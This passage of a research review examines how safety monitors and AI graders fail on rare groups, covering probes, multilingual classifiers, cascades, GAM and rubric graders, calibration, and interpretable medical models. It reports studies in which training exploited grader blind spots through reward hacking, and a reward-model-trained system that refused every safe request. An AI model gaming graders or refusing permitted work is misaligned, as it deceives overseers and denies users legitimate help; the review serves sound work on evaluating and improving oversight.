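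An auditor also can't always tell from a feature's label that the feature works only for the majority. In one task, the probe had to detect whether a text contained the phrase "living room". The feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active for English and completely inactive for French. Removing features that seemed irrelevant improved the probe's AUC on the French texts by only 0.024.

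The problem may lie partly in the autoencoders. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, the rarest meant to be active in about one sample in 2,000. Sparse autoencoders produced poor probes there too, although the data had the kind of structure they are designed to find. The autoencoders had 4,096 features, so at most a quarter of the true features could each have a matching one. Because training minimises total reconstruction error, rare features are probably the most likely to lack a match.

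### Reusing a probe on new models and prompts

Developers often replace their language models, and retraining the probe each time takes work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tested whether probes can be reused without retraining. The study trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of a stronger model.

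The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, even though the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one differed by 17 to 35 degrees between models. AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the kind of prompts used for training and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another source.

The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with harmful ones that use the same alarming words. On held-out XSTest prompts, the probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, while the best classifier that used only the text scored 0.728. On the other source, OR-Bench, the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640, with the Llama probe only 0.03 above the text classifier. The probes therefore seem to detect a mix of alarming wording and actual harmfulness.

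The practical cost falls on people who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. At the default threshold of 50%, the probes on the base models flagged 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. If such prompts make up 1% of harmless traffic, they add less than half a percentage point to the overall false alarm rate. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary instructions would miss the problem completely. (The labels come from the benchmark's own moderation process, so some of the "harmless" prompts may be debatable.)

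The threshold also transferred much less well than the ranking. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, although their AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, had hardly changed. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

### Larger classifiers and minority languages

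A more complex monitor can also fail minorities. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the company Astroware AI, describes two language models trained to classify prompts, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The company trained them on 46 languages and reports these results for different language groups:

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Missed, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Missed, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
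| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The smaller model detected more than 94% of harmful prompts in Indic languages but also flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones, which a developer who checked only recall would miss. The larger model, five times the size, had fewer false alarms but missed more harmful prompts in both of the weak groups.

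The group names may be broader than the languages tested. The reported averages match what a test in 17 languages would give if Hindi were the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. In that case, the results would not measure performance in Tamil or Vietnamese.

The company blames a lack of harmful training examples in these languages, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, compared with 45.4% of the English data. The share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, at 25.4%, yet their false alarm rate was close to the English one.

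The errors in an earlier version had a clearer cause. The company had translated only harmful prompts, so the model learned that text in a non-Latin script was probably harmful. It flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. The company then also translated matching harmless prompts. A readable model trained on the same data could have learned the same false rule, but a reviewer might have noticed a curve that raised the score for every non-Latin script.

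### What a cascade can and cannot recover

In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. The best version had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as using Flash for everything. The probe sent about 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main results, but 3% according to an appendix.

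For any group of harmful prompts, the recall of such a cascade is

recall = a + b × r

where a is the share that the probe flags outright, b is the share it forwards, and r is the share of forwarded prompts that the second classifier catches. Even if r is 100%, recall cannot exceed a + b.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmful prompts belong to a rare group. The probe flags nothing outright, and it forwards 960 of the other 980 prompts to a second classifier but only 4 of the 20. If the second classifier is perfect, the system catches 964 prompts, for an overall recall of 96.4%, but its recall on the rare group is 20%. If the second classifier caught only 90% of what it received, recall on the group would be 18%. Replacing that classifier with a perfect one would therefore raise the group's recall by two percentage points, while doubling the share of the group that the probe forwards would raise it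 to 36%.

Forwarding more cases helps only if the missed ones have scores near the lower threshold. Suppose six of the 16 missed prompts score just below it, while the other ten score as low as questions about cooking. Lowering the threshold slightly would recover the six, but to recover the other ten, the developer would have to forward almost everything, which defeats the purpose of a cascade. In the dilution example, the long harmful prompt scored 12.0% and its harmless counterpart 11.9%, so a cascade that forwards prompts between 30% and 70% would clear both.

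The usual way of choosing the thresholds makes such confident misses likely to persist. Kramár and colleagues start from a cascade that sends every prompt to Flash, then let the probe decide more of the prompts with the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they choose the change that adds the least error per Flash call avoided. The lowest scores belong almost entirely to harmless prompts, so clearing them avoids many calls and adds little error. In the example above, clearing the ten lowest-scoring harmful prompts adds only one percentage point to the overall miss rate and may avoid hundreds of thousands of calls.

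Polynomial classifiers can also work as a cascade, with the same weakness. Oldfield and colleagues stop after the linear term if its probability is far enough from 50%, and compute the higher terms only for uncertain prompts. This often gave about the same F1 as computing every term. But the F1 scores don't show whether the gains of almost ten points on privacy and stereotypes remain. They may not, because the higher terms are never computed for prompts that the linear term has confidently classified as harmless.

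### Sampling the cases that nobody flagged

A developer can look for confident misses by checking a random sample of all the prompts that the probe cleared, regardless of their scores. A developer who checks only prompts near the threshold will not find the confident misses.

In a hypothetical service with a million prompts a day, the probe clears 80 harmful prompts from a rare group every day. The developer sends a random 0.5% of cleared prompts to the second classifier, or about 5,000 a day, compared with 80,000 if the cascade forwards 8% of all traffic. On average, the sample contains 0.4 of the group's harmful prompts a day, or 12 in 30 days. Each represents 200 cleared prompts, so finding 12 would suggest that the probe had missed about 2,400 that month.

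People still need to review what the second classifier flags. If it wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless prompts, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on ordinary short ones, it would raise about 15 false alarms a day in the sample, or 450 in a month. Reviewers would then read about 460 prompts to find the 12 harmful ones. This is manageable, but a rarer group would require a larger sample or a longer wait to find as many.

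The developer can find cases faster by sampling suspected weak spots more heavily. If the developer checks 5% of very long prompts and 0.5% of the rest, each long prompt in the sample stands for 20 prompts and each of the others for 200, and any estimate of the total has to use these weights. The developer still needs to sample some of everything, because they may not have thought of the group that the probe misses.

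The second classifier may also miss cases from the group. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed more than half of the long harmful prompts, so checking a sample with it would have made the averaged probe look much better than it was. At least part of the sample should therefore go directly to human reviewers, including some who can read its languages.

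## Simple models as graders of AI outputs

Developers mostly use a grader's scores in bulk, either averaging them to compare AI systems or training a system to raise them. A grading error on a rare kind of output can therefore change which system a company releases or what a system learns, even if nobody looks at the output.

Simple graders usually have two layers. A language model, called a judge, reads the output and answers narrow questions about it, and a small formula combines the answers into a score. People can read the formula, but they can't see how the judge reached its answers. Either layer can miss a rare kind of harm.

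### How the main designs form a score

One design uses a GAM to combine the scores of several judges. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) prompted language models to act as ten judges, each scoring one quality of an answer, such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, from 0 to 4. The GAM adds up ten smooth curves, one per judge, to predict a rater's overall rating. It could, for example, treat harmlessness scores of 3 and 4 alike but steeply penalise scores below 1.

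Other graders use a single judge and its written explanation. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, convert the explanation into a long list of numbers, φ(e), and fit a generalised linear model to human scores. Its simplest version is

score = θ·φ(e) + θb·b + c

where b is the judge's own score. If θ and c are zero and θb is 1, this is just the original judge, so refitting can in principle only help. Like an activation probe, the model is small but no person can read it.

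SafetyAnalyst, a system for deciding whether a prompt is safe to answer, has more meaningful inputs. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, use language models to list who might be affected if an AI complied, what actions might harm or benefit them, and what effects would follow. Each effect gets a likelihood, an extent and an immediacy. The harmfulness score is a sum over all the effects in this tree:

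H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

Benefits count negatively, and γ discounts benefits and delayed effects. The researchers fitted the 28 weights to 250 harmful and 250 benign prompts. The system averaged an F1 of 0.81 on public tests, while existing moderation systems averaged less than 0.72.

The fitted model gives almost no weight to low-likelihood effects, and a "major" harm counts no more than a "significant" one. A prompt whose only danger is a small chance of catastrophe would therefore score close to zero. These weights may well fit the 500 prompts best, because harmless prompts also have unlikely bad effects. For instance, the tree for a question about the causes of the Rwandan genocide includes a low likelihood of emotional harm to the user.

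OpenAI's rule-based rewards combine a readable formula with an ordinary reward model, a neural network that scores answers. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a policy on refusals into yes/no propositions, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φi that each proposition is true of an answer, and the total reward is

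R = R(helpfulness model) + Σ wi·φi

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers of known rank for each prompt. For a prompt that the system should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimises max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), which is zero only if the better answer scores at least one point higher. Because every prompt has several kinds of answer, a kind that is rare in real traffic need not be rare in the fitting data.

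Explicit rules can also protect minorities whom raters overlook. Some of OpenAI's annotators preferred answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not help users elsewhere. But how well rules work depends on the language model that applies them. Averaged over the propositions, accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest model tested to 94% for the largest.

An additive rubric is simpler still, because people or language models assign the points directly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) adds the points for every criterion an answer meets, divides by the total positive points, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for naming the likely cause, 2 for plain language and −6 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that meets all four criteria scores (10 − 6) / 10 = 0.4, but it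 scores 1 if the judge overlooks the dangerous dose.

The selection threshold for sparse models doesn't apply to such a rubric, because no fitting procedure can drop a criterion for being rare. But the rubric may omit a rare criterion from the start. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that rubrics written by off-the-shelf language models matched physicians' rubrics poorly, and proposed measuring the share of expert criteria that have no close match in the generated rubric.

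Even a well-chosen criterion fails if the judge can't apply it. Rao and Callison-Burch asked Gemini 3 Flash to classify the length of 100 chatbot answers. It was right 81% of the time and identified 70% of the answers that were too short, but only 14% of those that were too long. Raising the formula's penalty for excessive length would have little effect, because the judge would usually miss the answers that were too long.

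### A GAM that hardly used its harmlessness judge

Sprejer and colleagues tested their GAM on 2,000 samples from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers. They used a language model instead of people to rate the answers. The model played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, with one chosen at random to rate each answer.

The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains. The GAM scored 0.575 and a small neural network 0.578, a negligible difference on a test set of about 400 answers. The plain average of the ten judges scored 0.498, and the best single judge 0.353.

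The harmlessness judge contributed almost nothing to the GAM's predictions, which the researchers call concerning for safety-critical uses. This may be because few answers in such a dataset are harmful, which leaves a harmlessness score little to explain. That is hard to check because the researchers defined importance as one minus the p-value of a judge's curve, averaged over 20 training runs with slightly different settings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a curve at least this far from flat if the judge had no real effect. The measure therefore reflects how strong the evidence for an effect is, and is a poor guide to its size. A judge with no effect would have an importance of about 0.5 on average.

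Suppose that ratings typically differ from the GAM's predictions by 1.3 points, that a harmful answer loses one point, and that no other judge detects the harm. With 1,600 training answers, the expected importance depends on how many are harmful:

| Harmful answers | Typical p-value | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

A flexible curve would need somewhat more examples than this. Still, rarity alone explains a low importance only if very few answers were harmful or the raters hardly minded the ones that were. The study's main text doesn't report the distribution of harmlessness scores, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

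Rarity may not fully explain why the harmlessness judge contributed so little, because the judge of explanatory depth also contributed very little, although answers of every kind differ in depth. A likely reason is that the judges overlap. The truthfulness judge is told to reserve its lowest scores for serious falsehoods, including dangerous medical or legal misinformation, and the harmlessness judge is told to deduct marks for factual errors on sensitive topics. If the other nine judges together predict most of the harmlessness score, its own curve adds little. The harmlessness scale also mixes opposite faults, since both vague safety advice and excessive apologies put an answer between 2.0 and 2.9.

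A developer might remove the lowest-ranked judges to save computation. Suppose 0.5% of answers are harmful in a way that only the harmlessness judge detects, and each should be rated two points lower. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, removing that judge would lower R² by only 0.005, and a test set of 400 would contain about two such answers. Sprejer and colleagues suggest instead using the rankings to notice when a GAM relies too little on a safety judge.

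The study also shows how a single figure can hide unusual raters. When the researchers trained a separate GAM for each character, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Because each GAM was trained on only one character's ratings, the gap was not caused by fitting the majority at the expense of the others. The researchers suspect that some characters rated less consistently than others, but perhaps none of the ten judges measured what the child character wanted.

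Predicting the average rating of all 14 characters raised R² to 0.695, but the child's rating makes up only a fourteenth of that average. A developer who chose this target for its higher R² could end up with a grader that serves the child no better than before.

### When the worse model looks safer

A grader that misses a rare kind of harm can rank two AI systems in the wrong order. Suppose it catches 90% of common harms and 30% of a rare kind, and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. Model A produces only common harms. Model B produces fewer of these but many more of the rare kind:

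| Share of all outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common harms | 5% | 3% |
| Rare kind of harm | 0% | 5% |
| **Truly harmful** | **5%** | **8%** |
| Common harms flagged | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Rare harms flagged | 0% | 1.5% |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| **Total flagged** | **6.4%** | **6.0%** |

Model B is harmful 60% more often, yet it looks slightly safer. Testing more outputs makes this mistake more convincing. The 0.4-point difference is well within chance with 1,000 outputs per model, but with 100,000 it is more than three times its standard error, so the developer would have statistically significant evidence for the wrong conclusion.

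Analysts often correct for a grader's errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. In terms of recall and false alarms, it is

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

The developer estimates the two error rates on a human-labelled calibration set. If that set contains only common harms, the estimated recall is 90%. The corrected figure for model A is then (6.4 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 5.0%, which is right. For model B it is (6.04 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 4.6%, little more than half the true figure, so B still looks safer than A.

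Adding rare harms to a shared calibration set doesn't correct the order of the two models. If the developer pools the harmful outputs of both models in the proportions above, recall is 67%, and the corrected figures are 6.8% for A and 6.2% for B. The formula subtracts the same number from both flagged shares and divides both results by the same number, so using the same recall and false alarm rate for both models can't change their order as long as recall is higher than the false alarm rate.

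Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers from the test set, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. That condition fails here because recall depends on the kind of harm. The correction works if the developer measures recall separately for each model. Recall on model B's harmful outputs is (3 × 90% + 5 × 30%) / 8 = 52.5%, and using this value in the correction gives the right answer of 8.0%.

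A judge's error rates vary with the model it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions and measured its Youden's J, which is recall minus false alarm rate. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. Comparing the two models with a shared calibration identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. A difference near zero is necessary for sharing calibration but doesn't prove that sharing is safe.

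Measuring the grader's recall for each model takes much of the labelling work that the grader was meant to save. To find about 100 harmful outputs from model B, people would have to label about 1,250 random ones. Those labels alone would be enough to estimate its harm rate at 8%, give or take 1.5 points. The grader can still narrow that range. PPI++, a method that Fiedler tested, starts with the share of outputs that people labelled harmful and adjusts it according to how the grader's scores differ between the labelled sample and the full test set. It was more stable than Rogan-Gladen in simulations because it uses human labels of outputs from the model being evaluated.

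Rescaling a judge's reported defect rate cannot correct it if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, describes a test where this happened and the corrected rate was uninformative. For a judge that finds about a fifth of defects, the study estimates that a reported rate of one in ten means a true rate of 29% to 56%, though it offers this only as an order of magnitude.

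Published rankings also depend on the choice of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch compared AI research assistants on 65 questions. Gemini's assistant beat OpenAI's by a statistically significant margin when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, but not when Gemini 3 Flash was. An earlier evaluation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 had put OpenAI's slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.693.

### How training makes a rare error common

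In the ranking example, each model's mix of harms stays fixed while the developer tests it, but training changes that mix. In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

Consider an AI system that receives dangerous requests. It gets 1 point for a helpful answer and 0.5 for a polite refusal, and loses 1 point if the same grader flags the answer as harmful:

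| Response | Flagged | Average reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common kind of harm | 90% | 0.10 | 20% | 0% |
| Rare kind of harm | 30% | 0.70 | 1% | 60% |
| Refusal | 2% | 0.48 | 79% | 40% |

The shares after training are hypothetical, but the rewards determine which rise and which fall. Training removes the harms that the grader catches and increases the kind it mostly misses. The share of harmful responses rises from 21% to 60%, while the share flagged falls from 19.9% to 18.8%. A developer who tracks progress with the same grader would see a small improvement. The change can also be fast. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the rare kind by 1.2, its share grows from 1% to over 60% in 28 rounds.

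Mu and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar problem in the data behind a reward model. They trained a baseline system on human rankings with too few examples of raters ranking refusals of safe requests low. After reinforcement learning, the baseline had a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. After the researchers fixed the data, human evaluators found that the new version still refused 15% of safe requests, compared with 3% for the system trained with rule-based rewards.

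Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a grader's error rate matters less than whether training can exploit its errors. In one experiment they describe, reversing the rewards on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Training can exploit a consistent error on a rare kind of answer, whereas random errors favour no particular kind.

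Recent studies of rubric-based training show the same process with more natural errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. Before training, this judge wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of scientific ones, relative to a panel of three stronger judges. Among criteria that the judge credited for the first time at each checkpoint, the share rejected by the whole panel rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

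With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. But a better judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Only 8.6% of their weight went to penalising bad content or checking that claims were true. Judges using the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without a rubric. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

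A grader's rare errors can stay rare during training, at least for a while. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) biased a judge by adding a bonus for one superficial trait, such as particular words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of trait and task they tried. The researchers suspect that the traits in the other two were too rare in the model's answers for training to pick them up in time.

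A trait's rarity is weak protection against exploitation, because longer training gives the model more chances to produce the trait. On instruction-following tasks, exploitation began at about step 116 for favoured words and about step 478 for self-praise. Traits that already tended to accompany good answers spread earlier. On health questions, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

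A stronger judge can reveal the problem during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model on a separate medical test every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini's score for the test answers climbed to 72%, while Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The researchers avoid reading much into the size of the gap because one judge may be stricter, but a constant difference in strictness cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose.

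Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science test. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. Random omission also can't add a criterion for a rare harm missing from the original rubric.

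### Cheap and costly graders make the same mistakes

Using a more expensive judge to check a cheaper one helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. All five were tested on 5,003 text-criterion pairs that people had already judged. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models but were significantly more accurate in only a few comparisons.

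The researchers then looked at the cases where each of two decision models was most confident and wrong. In Jev's cases, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 48%. Some of these shared errors may reflect unwritten rating conventions, since the judges scored lower than the human raters on most of the graded scales.

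This adds a second limit to cascades, because the expensive model would usually repeat the cheap model's confident errors even if the cheap model forwarded them. No cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With the vendors' more expensive models as the second stage, the largest gain was 1.7 points.

Adding more judges has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. This implies a correlation ρ of about 0.44 between the judges, using the standard formula for the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). A GAM that combines ten such judges can't detect a harm that all ten miss, however it weights them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar overlap between their weak and strong judges. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, made about seven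 times as many errors as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

Agreement between judges can also come from the material they share. Lin (*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, 2026) had cheap and expensive models grade answers to 24 exam questions. With a rubric that usually included the official answer, the choice among the cheaper judges explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the expensive judges gave nearly the same marks. On a subset of questions, removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Removing the official answer as well cut reliability from 0.89 to 0.63, where 1 means the judges are interchangeable.

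A reference answer therefore makes a cheap grader more consistent, but Lin had no human raters to check whether the marks were right. If a student solves a problem by an unusual but valid method, a cheap judge and an expensive one may both mark it wrong because it doesn't match the key. Such errors can be concentrated in a small group. Gupta and Joshi describe a grader that had no reference answer and rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter.

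## What a person can and cannot learn by reading the model

If every judge makes the same mistake, comparing their scores won't reveal it, but a person who reads the model can sometimes find it by checking the model against what they know about the world.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one method produced readable rules, including a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

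The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home without that treatment. Testing accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in those records had also received intensive care.

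Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to correct it. But they couldn't tell what other patterns needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression instead, where they could change the weight on asthma directly.

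Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairwise terms on data from 14,199 of the pneumonia patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but they could remove the effect by setting one term to zero. The curves also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a pattern researchers on the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but would need to investigate further to confirm it.

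### Wrong terms and missing terms

The reviewers could see the asthma error because the model had an asthma term. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women might also receive unusually aggressive care and therefore look safer than they are, but pregnancy is not among the model's 46 features. If pregnant women survived more often for this reason, the model could reflect it only through other features, such as age and sex, and a reader would have no pregnancy curve to check.

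Sparse training can create the same blind spot for a feature that is in the data. In the earlier intensive-care example, the cyclic EBM's curve shows AIDS lowering the risk of death, which a doctor would probably question. The greedy EBM's curve is flat, so a doctor would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advises developers to keep potentially offending features in the model during training and remove their effects afterwards. Deleting these features first hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. This is good advice, but it works only if the training method uses the features.

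### Group effects hidden in other features

A model can treat a group differently even when its curve for that group is flat. Chang and colleagues warn that a sparse GAM can show no effect for race while correlated features, such as postcode, carry the racial bias in the data. On COMPAS, their greedy EBM showed almost no effect of race, but the equally accurate cyclic EBM showed a clear one.

Suppose a developer trains a monitor on severity scores from human raters, who score requests in a certain dialect one point too high. These requests make up 10% of the total. Certain slang appears in 80% of them and in 5% of other requests. If the model drops the dialect feature and keeps the slang feature, slang raises the score by 0.62 points, because 64% of requests with slang are in the dialect, compared with 2% of those without it.

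Requests in the dialect then score 0.46 points higher than others on average (0.75 × 0.62), so almost half of the raters' bias remains. The model also overrates requests from other people who use the slang. Someone reading the curves would see no effect of dialect and a plausible-looking effect of slang.

A reviewer can look for bias in how the model scores a group by comparing the group's average total score with everyone else's. The reviewer needs to know which requests belong to the group, but not how severe they really are. A gap doesn't prove that the model is biased, because the groups may really differ. Finding out whether they do requires tests with reliable labels.

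The example also shows why a curve does not measure cause and effect. If the developer put the dialect feature back and retrained the model, the slang effect would disappear. Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their medical curves, which adding or removing correlated features can change.

### Importance charts

The pneumonia model had 56 terms, few enough for a person to read them all. The same paper's hospital readmission model had 4,456, so reviewers need a ranking to decide which ones to read.

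The usual ranking orders features by average absolute contribution, which can put a rare but important feature near the bottom. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers who use interpretability tools. All ten relied on such rankings, although some knew of this weakness.

For a yes/no feature with prevalence p and effect d, the centred curve has a value of (1 − p)d for cases with the feature and −pd for the rest. The average absolute value is therefore 2p(1 − p)d. The table compares this measure with two alternatives that Okeson and colleagues tried, for effects in log-odds:

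| Measure of importance | Rare strong feature (0.5% of cases, effect 2) | Common weak feature (50% of cases, effect 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute contribution | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Highest minus lowest contribution | 2 | 0.1 |
| 95th minus 5th percentile | 0 | 0.1 |

The percentile measure is less sensitive to outliers, but it leaves out any yes/no feature with a prevalence below 5%, and only the full range ranks the rare feature first.

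The choice of measure also affects how features rank on real data. In a model that Okeson and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset, losses on investments ranked eighth by average contribution and second by range. But one extreme case can determine the full range, so a high rank by range may reflect a data error or noise that the model has learned.

InterpretML's *Group Importances* explains that the software's summary chart ranks terms by average contribution and shows only the top 15. In its example, an EBM trained on the Adult dataset, race ranks 16th, so the chart would leave it out. A census sampling weight, which describes the survey more than the person, ranks tenth. Developers can print the full list and rank terms by range with the `min_max` option.

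Okeson and colleagues then showed seven of the developers several rankings of the same model. Five looked, or said they would look, for features whose rank changed between measures, to find errors or unusual behaviour. One traced the high average for investment gains to a few extreme values. Another, working with medical data, noticed a group of patients with implausibly low blood pressure. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. But several worried about the extra time, and seven people are too few to show that the rankings improve finished models.

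### How certain each part of a curve is

A curve has a value even where the data contain no cases. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so no data supported the curve's values in that range.

A model can be almost as misleading where it has few training cases as where it has none. The pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients aged 105 than for those aged 95. Caruana and colleagues doubt that the drop is real, because few patients were that old and the error bars were wide enough to allow for no drop.

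InterpretML draws error bars on each curve and a histogram of the cases below it. According to InterpretML's *What the FAQ*, the error bars are rough estimates. An EBM averages models that are each trained on a random 85% of the data, and each error bar shows the standard deviation of those models at that point.

These models share most of their training data, so they can agree more closely than models trained on new data would. For a simple average of a group's outcomes, the standard deviation between samples that each contain 85% of the data is √(0.15 / 0.85), or 42%, of the true standard error. An error bar extending that far on each side would contain the true value about a third of the time, instead of the usual two thirds. An EBM is more complicated than an average, so the exact figure will differ.

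Error bars also don't measure mistakes that all the models make. If they all drop the same rare feature, its curve is flat and its error bar has no width. A reader could easily take this as strong evidence that the feature doesn't matter.

In January 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed a better-founded alternative that gives each curve a confidence band. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features, repeatedly retraining an ordinary EBM produced intervals that were meant to contain the true value 95% of the time but did so only 29% to 51% of the time. One version of the new method achieved about 95%, but its intervals were five to seven times as wide and its predictions were less accurate.

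The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail for rare groups:

- The true outcome is a sum of separate curves without sudden jumps, so no effect depends on a combination of features.
- No region of the data is nearly empty.
- The random variation in the outcome is the same for every case.
- Each leaf of a tree contains a number of cases that grows roughly as n^(2/3), or about 460 of 10,000 if the constant is 1.

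With leaves that large, a group of 50 can't have its own leaf, so the curve would blend it with many other cases. The method also doesn't yet cover yes/no outcomes, which most monitors predict. For now, it is more useful for graders that predict a numerical score, where their curves have plenty of data.

### Whether seeing the formula helps people catch errors

Reviewers who approve a model have time to study it, but its users must usually judge one case after another. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people make these judgments. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression.

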